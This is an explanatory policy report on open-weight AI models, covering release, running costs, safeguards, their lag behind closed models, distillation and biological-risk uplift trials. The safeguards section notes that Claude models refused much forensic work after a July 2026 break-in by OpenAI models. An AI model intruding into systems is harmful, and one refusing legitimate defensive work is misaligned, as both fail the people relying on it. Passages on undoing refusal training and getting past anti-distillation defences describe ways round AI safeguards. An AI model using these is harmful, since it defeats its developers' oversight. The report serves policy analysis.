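# Open-weight models under an AI slowdown or restricted access

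## What open-weight models are and what a slowdown can reach

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A closed model stays on servers controlled by its developer or a licensed host, and users can only send it requests. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT work this way. Proposals to slow AI down mostly concern the frontier, the most capable models at a given time. These are closed models from a few companies, and open-weight models trail them by some months.

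If the United States government ordered those companies to stop training new frontier models, the next generation of closed models would not arrive, but saved copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep working. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, put the model's weights on the public repository Hugging Face in early November 2026. Anyone who has saved a copy since then could still use it, share it and train it further. The order would not bind Moonshot, so the company might also release a successor.

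### What a developer hands over

A model's weights define how it behaves by setting how much importance it gives to different parts of its input (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Kimi K3, the July 2026 model from which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Moonshot stores them in a compressed format of about four bits each, for a total of roughly 1.4 terabytes (R&D World, *China’s Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks*), which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

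Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places open-weight models, whose weights are public, between closed models and open-source models, whose training data and code are public too. In a typical case, NVIDIA lists the size of Kimi K3's training data and Moonshot's method of collecting it as undisclosed. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls this kind of release "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), because outsiders can run the model but cannot see how its developer built it.

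That gap is serious for science but hardly matters for misuse, because adapting a model to a new purpose requires the weights but not the original data. Özcan and colleagues therefore treat access to weights as the concern for governance.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone. The developer can delete its download page and a repository can take the file down, but neither step removes the copies that people have already made. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from the state outlet People's Daily Online. Download counts overstate the number of holders, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and most of those downloads are probably of small models. Even so, a tiny fraction of that figure would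 be far more copies than anyone could find and erase.

Licences do not restore control over released weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants permission free of charge to any person who obtains a copy. The conditions on K3.1 Pro concern money and branding. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. Terms like these work on firms with lawyers and revenue, but stricter terms have worked poorly on anyone else. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway, which Özcan and colleagues cite as evidence of weak enforcement.

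A government can take a closed model offline with one order to the company that runs it. Stanford HAI recounts that in 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Even if the same order could have bound Moonshot, it would have shut down a website without removing the copies of the weights that others already had.

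### The cost of training, further training and running

A pause on training affects the most expensive step in a model's lifecycle, but people who download the model never have to pay for that step.

The cost of producing a model from nothing is hard to estimate. In November 2025, a reported figure of $4.6 million circulated for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, quotes the company's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, as saying that the number was not official and that the total is hard to quantify because research and experiments make up a major part of it. The true cost is therefore likely to be well above such reported figures, and K3 is much larger than K2.

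Running K3 costs less but is still expensive. The model activates only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), but all 2.8 trillion must sit in memory, as Business Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* points out. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models run on. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) estimated that the hardware for such a cluster would cost about 17 million yuan (around $2.5 million) and draw 45 kilowatts, far more than a household connection supplies.

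That recommendation suits a company serving many customers at speed, but a single determined user needs less. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, write that the compressed model runs well on two servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and fits on one. Such a server usually holds eight chips, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* puts the cost at $2.26 per chip per hour for a large cloud company that owns its chips. One server therefore costs about $18 an hour, or some $158,000 for a year of continuous use. Renters pay more, but at the owner's rate the disputed $4.6 million for the older model would cover nearly thirty years of running K3 on one server.

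An individual can store K3 at home but cannot run it there, while a small firm or a group with modest funds can rent the hardware to run it. Smaller open models run on a good personal computer but are much weaker. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which people run locally, scores 20 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 47 for K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

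Further training falls between the other two activities in cost, and may be the most awkward of the three for a slowdown. It means adjusting finished weights with new data or practice tasks. The American legal software company Harvey built its model Tenet from Kimi K3 in about two months, using some 1,750 simulated legal work environments, according to the Xinhua reporter 吴 (2026) in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*. Harvey says Tenet fully completed almost twice as many comprehensive legal tasks as the original. Feng and Bertoncini, whose company sells such training as a service, got a K3 coding agent to match within a day what a model roughly a tenth of its size had reached in several days. The work still needs a data centre, because a full snapshot of K3 in the middle of training takes up about 28 terabytes, twenty times the size of the published file.

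Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, the leading open model at the end of 2026, as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on training after the large first run. Legal thresholds usually refer to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A pause that counted only the compute used in the first run would not have stopped K3.1 Pro.

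### Which safeguards survive publication

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse. A closed service has several layers of them. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, and separate filters screen what users send and what the model returns. Because the traffic passes through the company's servers, staff can look for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. They can also fix a weakness for every user at once. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* emphasises that users of a closed service cannot retrain the model to remove any of these safeguards.

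Filters, monitoring and bans are part of the service, so they are not included when the weights are released. A cloud company that hosts an open model can add its own, but a user can avoid them by running a private copy. Refusal training is included because it is part of the weights. However, it changes what the model will answer without removing the underlying knowledge, so a skilled user can undo it with moderate effort, and others can download a copy that someone has already altered. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken it by accident when they train a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

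Keeping dangerous material out of the training data lasts better. *Deep Ignorance*, a study summarised in the same explainer on open-weight models, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove content related to biological risk. The models did little better than guessing on tests of that knowledge, while their general abilities held. They still scored well below an unfiltered model after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. However, a model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it in the request, for instance through a search tool. The test models were also about four hundred times smaller than Kimi K3, so the result may not carry over unchanged to models of that size.

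Moonshot has tried something similar at full size. It removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro, and by the company's own figures, which Metro Libre reports, the released model solves 81% of the problems on a hard cybersecurity test against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. That is a modest dent. Skill at attacking software overlaps heavily with skill at writing it, so a developer that wants an excellent programmer can probably filter out only so much. (Defenders have their own complaint about safeguards: Brookings recalls that Hugging Face, investigating a break-in by OpenAI models in July 2026, turned to an open model after Claude models refused much of the forensic work.)

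### Slowing, restricting access and restricting release

"Slowing AI down" can mean at least three different measures, which affect open models in different ways, though public debate often treats them as one policy.

A slowdown in the strict sense, also called pacing, deliberately reduces how fast frontier capability grows, up to a full pause. Restricted access lets development continue but delays the release of closed models or limits them to vetted users. A restriction on open release bars developers from publishing weights, or sets conditions for doing so, but doesn't limit training or closed services.

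| Measure | Frontier | Public closed models | Open models already published | Future open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | Advances more slowly or stops | Current ones stay; better ones come later | No change; holders can still train them further | Continue wherever the rule does not bind the developer, with less to copy from |
| Restricting access to closed models | Keeps advancing inside companies | The strongest arrive late or only for vetted users | No change | No direct effect, though developers have less closed output to learn from |
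| Restricting open release | No direct effect | No direct effect | Private copies remain; official downloads and hosting may end | Come later, with conditions or not at all, where a government can enforce the rule |

The column for models already published is nearly the same for every measure. None of the measures can recall a published file, so any benefit with respect to open models must come from the effects in the last column, some of which are indirect. Developers of open models may learn from closed ones through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Tom's Hardware reports that distillation is widely believed to explain much of Chinese labs' progress, though several of those labs dispute this, and that Anthropic tightened its defences against it in October 2026. The article also describes American limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies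 across Asia, which reportedly delayed Zhipu AI's releases. Neither case involved a rule about open weights. If these accounts are right, Washington can slow future open models from abroad, but not stop them, without the cooperation of the companies that make them.

### The leading open models in December 2026

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, led by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best public closed model. On engineer Sebastian Raschka's tracker, which uses a fixed version of a similar index, the two scored 337 and 368 on 3 December. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports these scores and says most major open models were two to six months behind at release. Moonshot reports more favorable results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents,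 where K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just under Claude Opus 5.5 and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Companies choose which test results to publish, so the outside indices are a better guide to general ability.

Other Chinese open models include GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which came out in November, and Xiaomi's MiMo line. Tencent published a preview of Hy4 in August and has promised to release the weights of the final version. Outside China, the French company Mistral also releases open models. Meta's Llama models were once the best-known open family, but Llama 4 disappointed in 2025. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August of that year. Among newer American releases, Inkling 2 Mini from Thinking Machines matched Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B in November.

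These companies publish for commercial reasons as well as on principle. Three days after Moonshot unveiled K3, it had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that giving away the weights lets the model spread on other people's machines. A company's decision about whether to publish can change. Alibaba announced in August that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, making it the first of its top-tier Max models with open weights. Three months later it released a preview of Qwen4-Max by subscription only and, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, disclosed no plan to open it.

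## How far open models trail the frontier, and what a slowdown does to the gap

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models could do roughly what the best closed models had done three to nine months earlier. The estimates vary this much mostly because researchers measure different things. The cause of the lag matters for policy as much as its size, because if open-weight developers keep up partly by learning from each new closed model, delaying or stopping closed models would slow open-weight progress too.

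### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open model's score on a set of tests and find the date when a closed model first scored as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this in June 2026 with the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. The 3.4 months measure only how long ago a closed model reached 51, so they don't show how long an open model would take to reach 60. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so these scores can't be compared with the 47 and 65 from November.

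scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls that second quantity the forward-looking gap. It is a forecast, and depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Zhipu, made one in June 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology. He expected China to have a model on par with Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year. Anthropic had given selected partners a preview of Mythos in April, so Tang was predicting a gap of eight months or so at most. The forward and backward gaps agree only while the lag stays constant, and it rarely does, because companies launch models in jumps. A lag can halve on the day of a release and then grow until the next one.

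Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, smooths out the jumps by repeating the comparison for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Its researchers took the open model with the highest score that day on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

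"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher score outright, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch likewise suspects that open developers tune their models to public benchmarks more than closed developers do. But some of the gap on private tests may come from the way open models are hosted, since testers often reach them through outside companies that may run them badly. Benchmark scores are also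 a loose guide to usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 of January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding jobs that brought Anthropic its revenue.

All of these figures are based on public release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out, so an analysis in ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. It starts from a separate Epoch comparison, which found that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. That gap is longer than the open-closed lag of three or four months, probably in part because the open models included Meta's American ones for much of the period.

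Estimates from the autumn of 2026 vary. In September Mozilla put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly that Epoch ran the same month. In November Tom's Hardware reported a projection that tighter chip rules and new defences against copying might widen the gap to as much as nine months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. For general ability, a reasonable working figure is four to seven months behind public closed models, and perhaps two months more behind unreleased ones.

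### The lag in hacking skill

An average lag across many skills can hide a longer or shorter lag in a dangerous one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for hacking ability since 2023 and published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which were candidates for the strongest open model at hacking when they came out.

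In the first part, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen of the tasks were within reach of technical people who know little about security, and eight normally require ten or more years in the field. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models from four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

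The second part used simulated computer networks. The main one was a company network of about 20 machines, where a model had to carry out a 32-step attack by itself. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The test can't show whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attack that works there might fail against a well-guarded company.

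From the two parts together, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper, with one full run on a simulated network costing $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at list prices, compared with about $85 with either Opus model. The testers made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they may have slightly underrated them.

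A bigger reservation is that the July study could not show how fast open models would match the jump in hacking ability that frontier models made in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains AISI had ever recorded that month. The study could not measure how long open models would take to catch up because GLM-5.2, which appeared two months after the jump, only matched models from two months before it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

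Later tests suggest that this step was harder for followers. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open models but could not complete the hardest levels. In October, Epoch placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on its cybersecurity index. This is the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests, so it is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

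### How followers draft behind the leader

The Chinese companies that lead in open models have far fewer advanced chips than the American companies they follow. ChinaTalk compares how they stay close to drafting in cycling, where a rider just behind another meets less wind and can hold the same speed with less effort.

Followers get some of the benefit before they copy anything, because once a leading lab shows that an approach works, others know it is worth pursuing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Methods then spread through blog posts, conversation and staff who change jobs. Followers can also wait for prices to fall. Leading labs pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement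 learning (RL) environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and sellers often offer the same material to others months later for much less. Spies may also steal research secrets or model weights.

Distillation is the part of drafting that depends most on access to closed models. The follower sends a closed model many requests in an area where that model excels and saves the answers. It then discards the bad ones, which is easiest with code because the follower can run it to see whether it works. Next, it trains its own model to give similar answers, and it can then improve that model further with its own reinforcement learning. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) explains that distillation can help at several stages of training, not just at the end.

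ChinaTalk recounts that Anthropic in February 2026 disclosed about 16 million exchanges by Chinese companies, some 13 million of them from a campaign by the developer MiniMax that focused on coding agents. A campaign by Alibaba, reported in September, involved 151 million. These are mostly accusations from a competitor, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model gained from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the gains as very uneven. A lab with no training process for a skill can improve enormously by distilling a little data from the leader in that skill, but most distillation is routine work in which a model cleans up existing text.

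### How much of the lead drafting recovers

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP infers from the historical relation between compute and capability that this advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the seven months that Epoch observes.

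Each further gain in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a lead in months should grow with the logarithm of the compute ratio. In the first step, the compute ratio of 16 is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to 3.25 months per doubling. This assumes that leading labs multiply their effective compute, which combines more chips and better methods, about thirteenfold every year.

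The estimated lead depends strongly on the compute ratio. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study in which America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. At the same rate per doubling, that means a lead of about 11 months. Just Security quotes a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of only 5.3. That would mean a lead of about eight months, hardly more than the observed one, leaving almost no difference for distillation to explain. This doesn't refute IFP, because national totals are a poor measure of what the leading labs have. American labs also use much of their compute to serve customers, so the ratio for compute spent on new models may be different.

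ChinaTalk concedes that evidence for the second step is thin. IFP calibrated its figure partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of R1. DeepSeek had full access to R1 and no defences to get past, and small models may gain more from distillation than large ones. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one channel. But if so, and if Chinese labs are nine months behind when unreleased models are counted, their lag without drafting would exceed 15 months. That is more than the compute ratio predicts, so the estimates agree less closely than the match with Epoch's seven months suggests.

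Kyle Chan disputes how much distillation explains. In written testimony to a congressional committee, he called the campaigns serious but argued that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese labs have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. ChinaTalk agrees that such innovations exist, particularly in efficiency, but replies that American labs learn from them too. It adds that labs with more compute can run more experiments, so there is no reason to expect them to find fewer ways to improve efficiency. Both arguments seem right, and they are consistent with a Chinese lab trailing by either nine months or a year without distillation.

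### New defences against distillation, and tighter chip controls

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, because another model learns more from a chain of reasoning than from a bare answer. They also run classifiers that flag extraction attempts, and they check any reasoning that users' software sends back. Anthropic reports early signs that these steps have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reports that its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Nobody outside the two companies appears to have confirmed either figure.

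ChinaTalk gives several reasons for doubt. A grey market in China resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some resellers also sell their customers' exchanges as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved substantially when trained on the reconstructions. Coding agents are especially hard to protect because they edit files and run tests on the customer's own computer, so the customer sees each action even when the reasoning is hidden. Chinese models are also closest to American ones in coding.

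A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* concludes that Washington should concentrate on chips. Distilled data is of little use to a lab that lacks the computing power to do the rest of the training or serve the finished model. The Commerce Department's stricter rules on renting chips to Chinese companies have had some effect, if Tom's Hardware is right that data centres elsewhere in Asia now have spare capacity. China's own chips are far from making up the shortfall. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the total computing power of Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027.

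Anthropic believes that closing both routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company sells closed models and has long campaigned for export controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, IFP's reasoning implies a lead of about 12 months if China can't distil, which matches the low end of Anthropic's range.

### What happens when closed models come out late

Critics of holding closed models back for safety testing say open models would catch up in the meantime, while supporters say closed models would stay ahead. A simple calculation shows how both can be right.

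Let *L* be the followers' lag in months before the policy, when companies release each model as soon as it is ready. Let *D* be the release delay the policy adds, in months, and let *s*, between 0 and 1, be the share of the followers' progress that depends on fresh releases. Late releases set the followers back by *sD* months, so their gap to the internal frontier becomes *L* + *sD*. The best public closed model is *D* months behind the internal frontier, so the open models trail it by *L* + *sD* − *D* months, or *L* − (1 − *s*)*D*. The numbers below are illustrative and assume a lag of seven months and a delay of six.

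| Share of progress that depends on fresh releases (*s*) | Gap to the internal frontier | Gap to public closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 1 month |
| 0.5 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 13 months | 7 months |

With *s* at one half, open models go from seven months behind the products on sale to four, and this is the comparison the critics are describing. The supporters are describing what staff inside a closed lab would see, which is the gap growing from seven months to ten.

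ChinaTalk's example corresponds to the bottom row. It assumes that drafting gains Chinese labs about six months and that American labs hold their models for six months longer, depriving the followers of about six months of fresh material. ChinaTalk therefore expects delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. A share of 1 is probably too high, because followers also do their own research, and because ideas, staff and stolen files can leave a company before its model is released. Actual release restrictions also let vetted customers in early, which opens another way for material to reach followers.

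A share of 0 is also implausible over a long period. In the top row, open models come within a month of the best public closed model. By then they could learn little more from it, so any part of their speed that came from copying it would fade. If the delay were longer than the original lag and followers did not need fresh releases, open models would overtake every closed model available to the public.

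### What happens when the frontier itself slows

In a true slowdown, labs don't build up unreleased progress, so their lead can shrink. Suppose American labs stopped completely with followers seven months behind. At their old pace, the followers would catch up in seven months. But that pace depended partly on learning from the leaders. ChinaTalk puts their lag without that help at 13 to 14 months, so followers relying only on their own resources would need about that long to catch up. The true figure would lie between the two, because followers could still learn from the last models released before the halt. If the frontier instead advanced at half speed, both times would double, to about 14 and 27 months. These estimates all assume that the followers' effective compute grows as fast as the frontier's has, which the chip controls may well prevent.

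The slowdown that ChinaTalk considers most representative is milder, limiting inputs to development such as how much compute a company may use or how far it may let AI automate its research. On IFP's figures, halving the American labs' compute would lower the ratio from 16 to 8 and shorten their lead by about three and a quarter months. ChinaTalk therefore expects such limits to use up a good part of the lead but not all of it, and thinks the United States could regulate without an agreement with China. But if distillation still won back 6.5 months, a cut to a quarter of current compute would remove the whole lead.

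mtslive, in *America First*, takes the argument about dependence further. If Chinese labs advance by distilling American models, the word "race" misleads, because a lab that needs someone to follow won't necessarily take over when the leader slows down. That holds as far as the leader's own level. Beyond it a former follower has to pay the full cost of progress, which its rivals used to bear.

Automating AI research could upset these calculations. The research is largely software work, and coding is the skill in which Chinese labs have followed the leaders most successfully. Once a lab's own models can do much of the research, it no longer needs a leader to follow, and its progress might accelerate whatever American labs do. Anthropic argues that more compute leads to better algorithms, and that the effect strengthens as models take over research. A slowdown that barred American labs from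 automating research would give up part of the advantage they get from compute, while Chinese labs remained free to use what they had. The seven-month and 13-month lag estimates don't account for this, because both come from a period when people did most of the work. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the ability to pace automated research through international coordination, which would avoid the problem if China took part.

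A government may be unwilling to slow down even if it keeps its lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and got no clear answer. She argues that how large a lead feels safe depends on fear of losing to China more than on any benchmark, and that "get ahead first" can then serve as a permanent argument against regulating the pace.

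These analyses are about China, and not all Chinese models are open. Anthropic observes that Chinese labs seem to be keeping more of their best models proprietary, and Alibaba's handling of Qwen4-Max fits that description. Chinese labs could therefore catch up with a slowed frontier while open models stay months behind them. If the labs keep publishing model weights, though, open models will eventually match what closed models could do when a halt began.

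## Pandemic risk from models anyone can download

The worst misuse that critics of open models commonly raise is a deliberately caused pandemic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost all the AI company leaders its reporters ask in private say a killer pathogen is the AI risk that troubles them most. Axios calls such an event plausible but not likely. How much open models add to the danger depends on what an attacker needs and how much of that a language model can supply.

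### What a biological attack requires

An attacker needs the intent to cause mass harm, knowledge of what to make and how, materials and equipment, the hands-on laboratory skill to make the work succeed, and a way to release the result. Lacking any one of these can stop the attack. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools such as a search engine.

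| Requirement | Where a language model could help | What stays with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Very little, though it might make a vague wish look achievable | Wanting to kill indiscriminately |
| Knowledge | Explaining published science, drafting plans | Noticing when an answer is wrong |
| Materials | Identifying what a task needs | Money, premises and sellers' checks |
| Hands-on skill | Suggesting why an experiment failed | Dexterity, practice and time |
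| Release | General planning | Doing it without being caught or failing |

The type of agent matters as much as these steps. Toxins harm only the people exposed to them, and anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, so the toll of an attack with either depends on how much the attacker makes and how widely it disperses. A contagious agent can keep infecting people after the attack, so one release could in principle start a pandemic. Because nobody can control where it spreads, it is also a poor weapon for anyone with a population to protect. Many tests of "biological risk" cover both toxins and contagious agents, but a model that helps someone produce a toxin may not help anyone start a pandemic.

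### The record of non-state attacks

Biological agents account for 0.02% of terrorist attacks, according to a medical-journal study cited in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The best-known American cases killed few people. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, sickening 751 people but killing none. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and sickened 17 more, by the FBI's count. No non-state group is known to have started a pandemic.

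The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had more resources for developing biological weapons than any other such group, including thousands of members, great wealth, its own laboratories and several trained scientists. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to make and release botulinum toxin and anthrax, but as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with them. It got further with sarin, a chemical nerve agent, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed former members for a 2011 CNAS study and concluded that chemical weapons had been easier for Aum to develop than biological ones.

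Aum had plenty of intent and money, so its failure suggests that expertise has been the limiting factor. A good adviser might have prevented that failure. Aum's scientists worked in secret and could not take their problems to outside specialists, but anyone with a private copy of a capable model can ask it why an experiment went wrong. A single case from thirty years ago can't show whether the answers would have been good enough to save Aum's programme.

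The anthrax letters suggest a different limit for experts, who have mostly lacked the intent to attack. The FBI concluded that the sender was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. He would have had the training and access that Aum lacked. Thousands of other people worldwide have comparable training, and almost none have attacked anyone.

Very few people have had both the will and the skill to start a pandemic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 100 million would try if able, which makes 80 people worldwide, and that one person in 10,000 has the skill. If will and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, that number would rise to 0.8, and the rarity of intent would provide far less protection. The real number of willing people is unknown. Daniel Kokotajlo,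 AI 2027's lead author, thinks few groups want pandemic weapons, and the historical record is consistent with that, but lone individuals may matter more if a model can do the work of a team.

Some expert forecasts are much more pessimistic than the historical record. Axios reports a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 despite efforts to reduce the risk. In the survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A large cyberattack could meet that definition, so the 12% is not an estimate of the chance of a pandemic.

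### Whether models make novices better in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest trial of whether a model can make up for a lack of laboratory skill. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 and recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on separate tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus common in gene therapy as a safe substitute for a dangerous one.

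Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had access to the internet alone. Participants received safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

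The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, so access to the models appeared to make no difference.

That result is weaker than it looks because so few people succeeded in either group. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because success was rarer than that, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely provided a modest benefit, but they may have slightly hindered people or made them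 more than twice as likely to succeed.

Other measures support the same conclusion. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended wrong genetic sequences and materials, errors that novices were poorly equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants with models found them less useful in the last week than in the second.

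The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, so a determined person might use the same models better.

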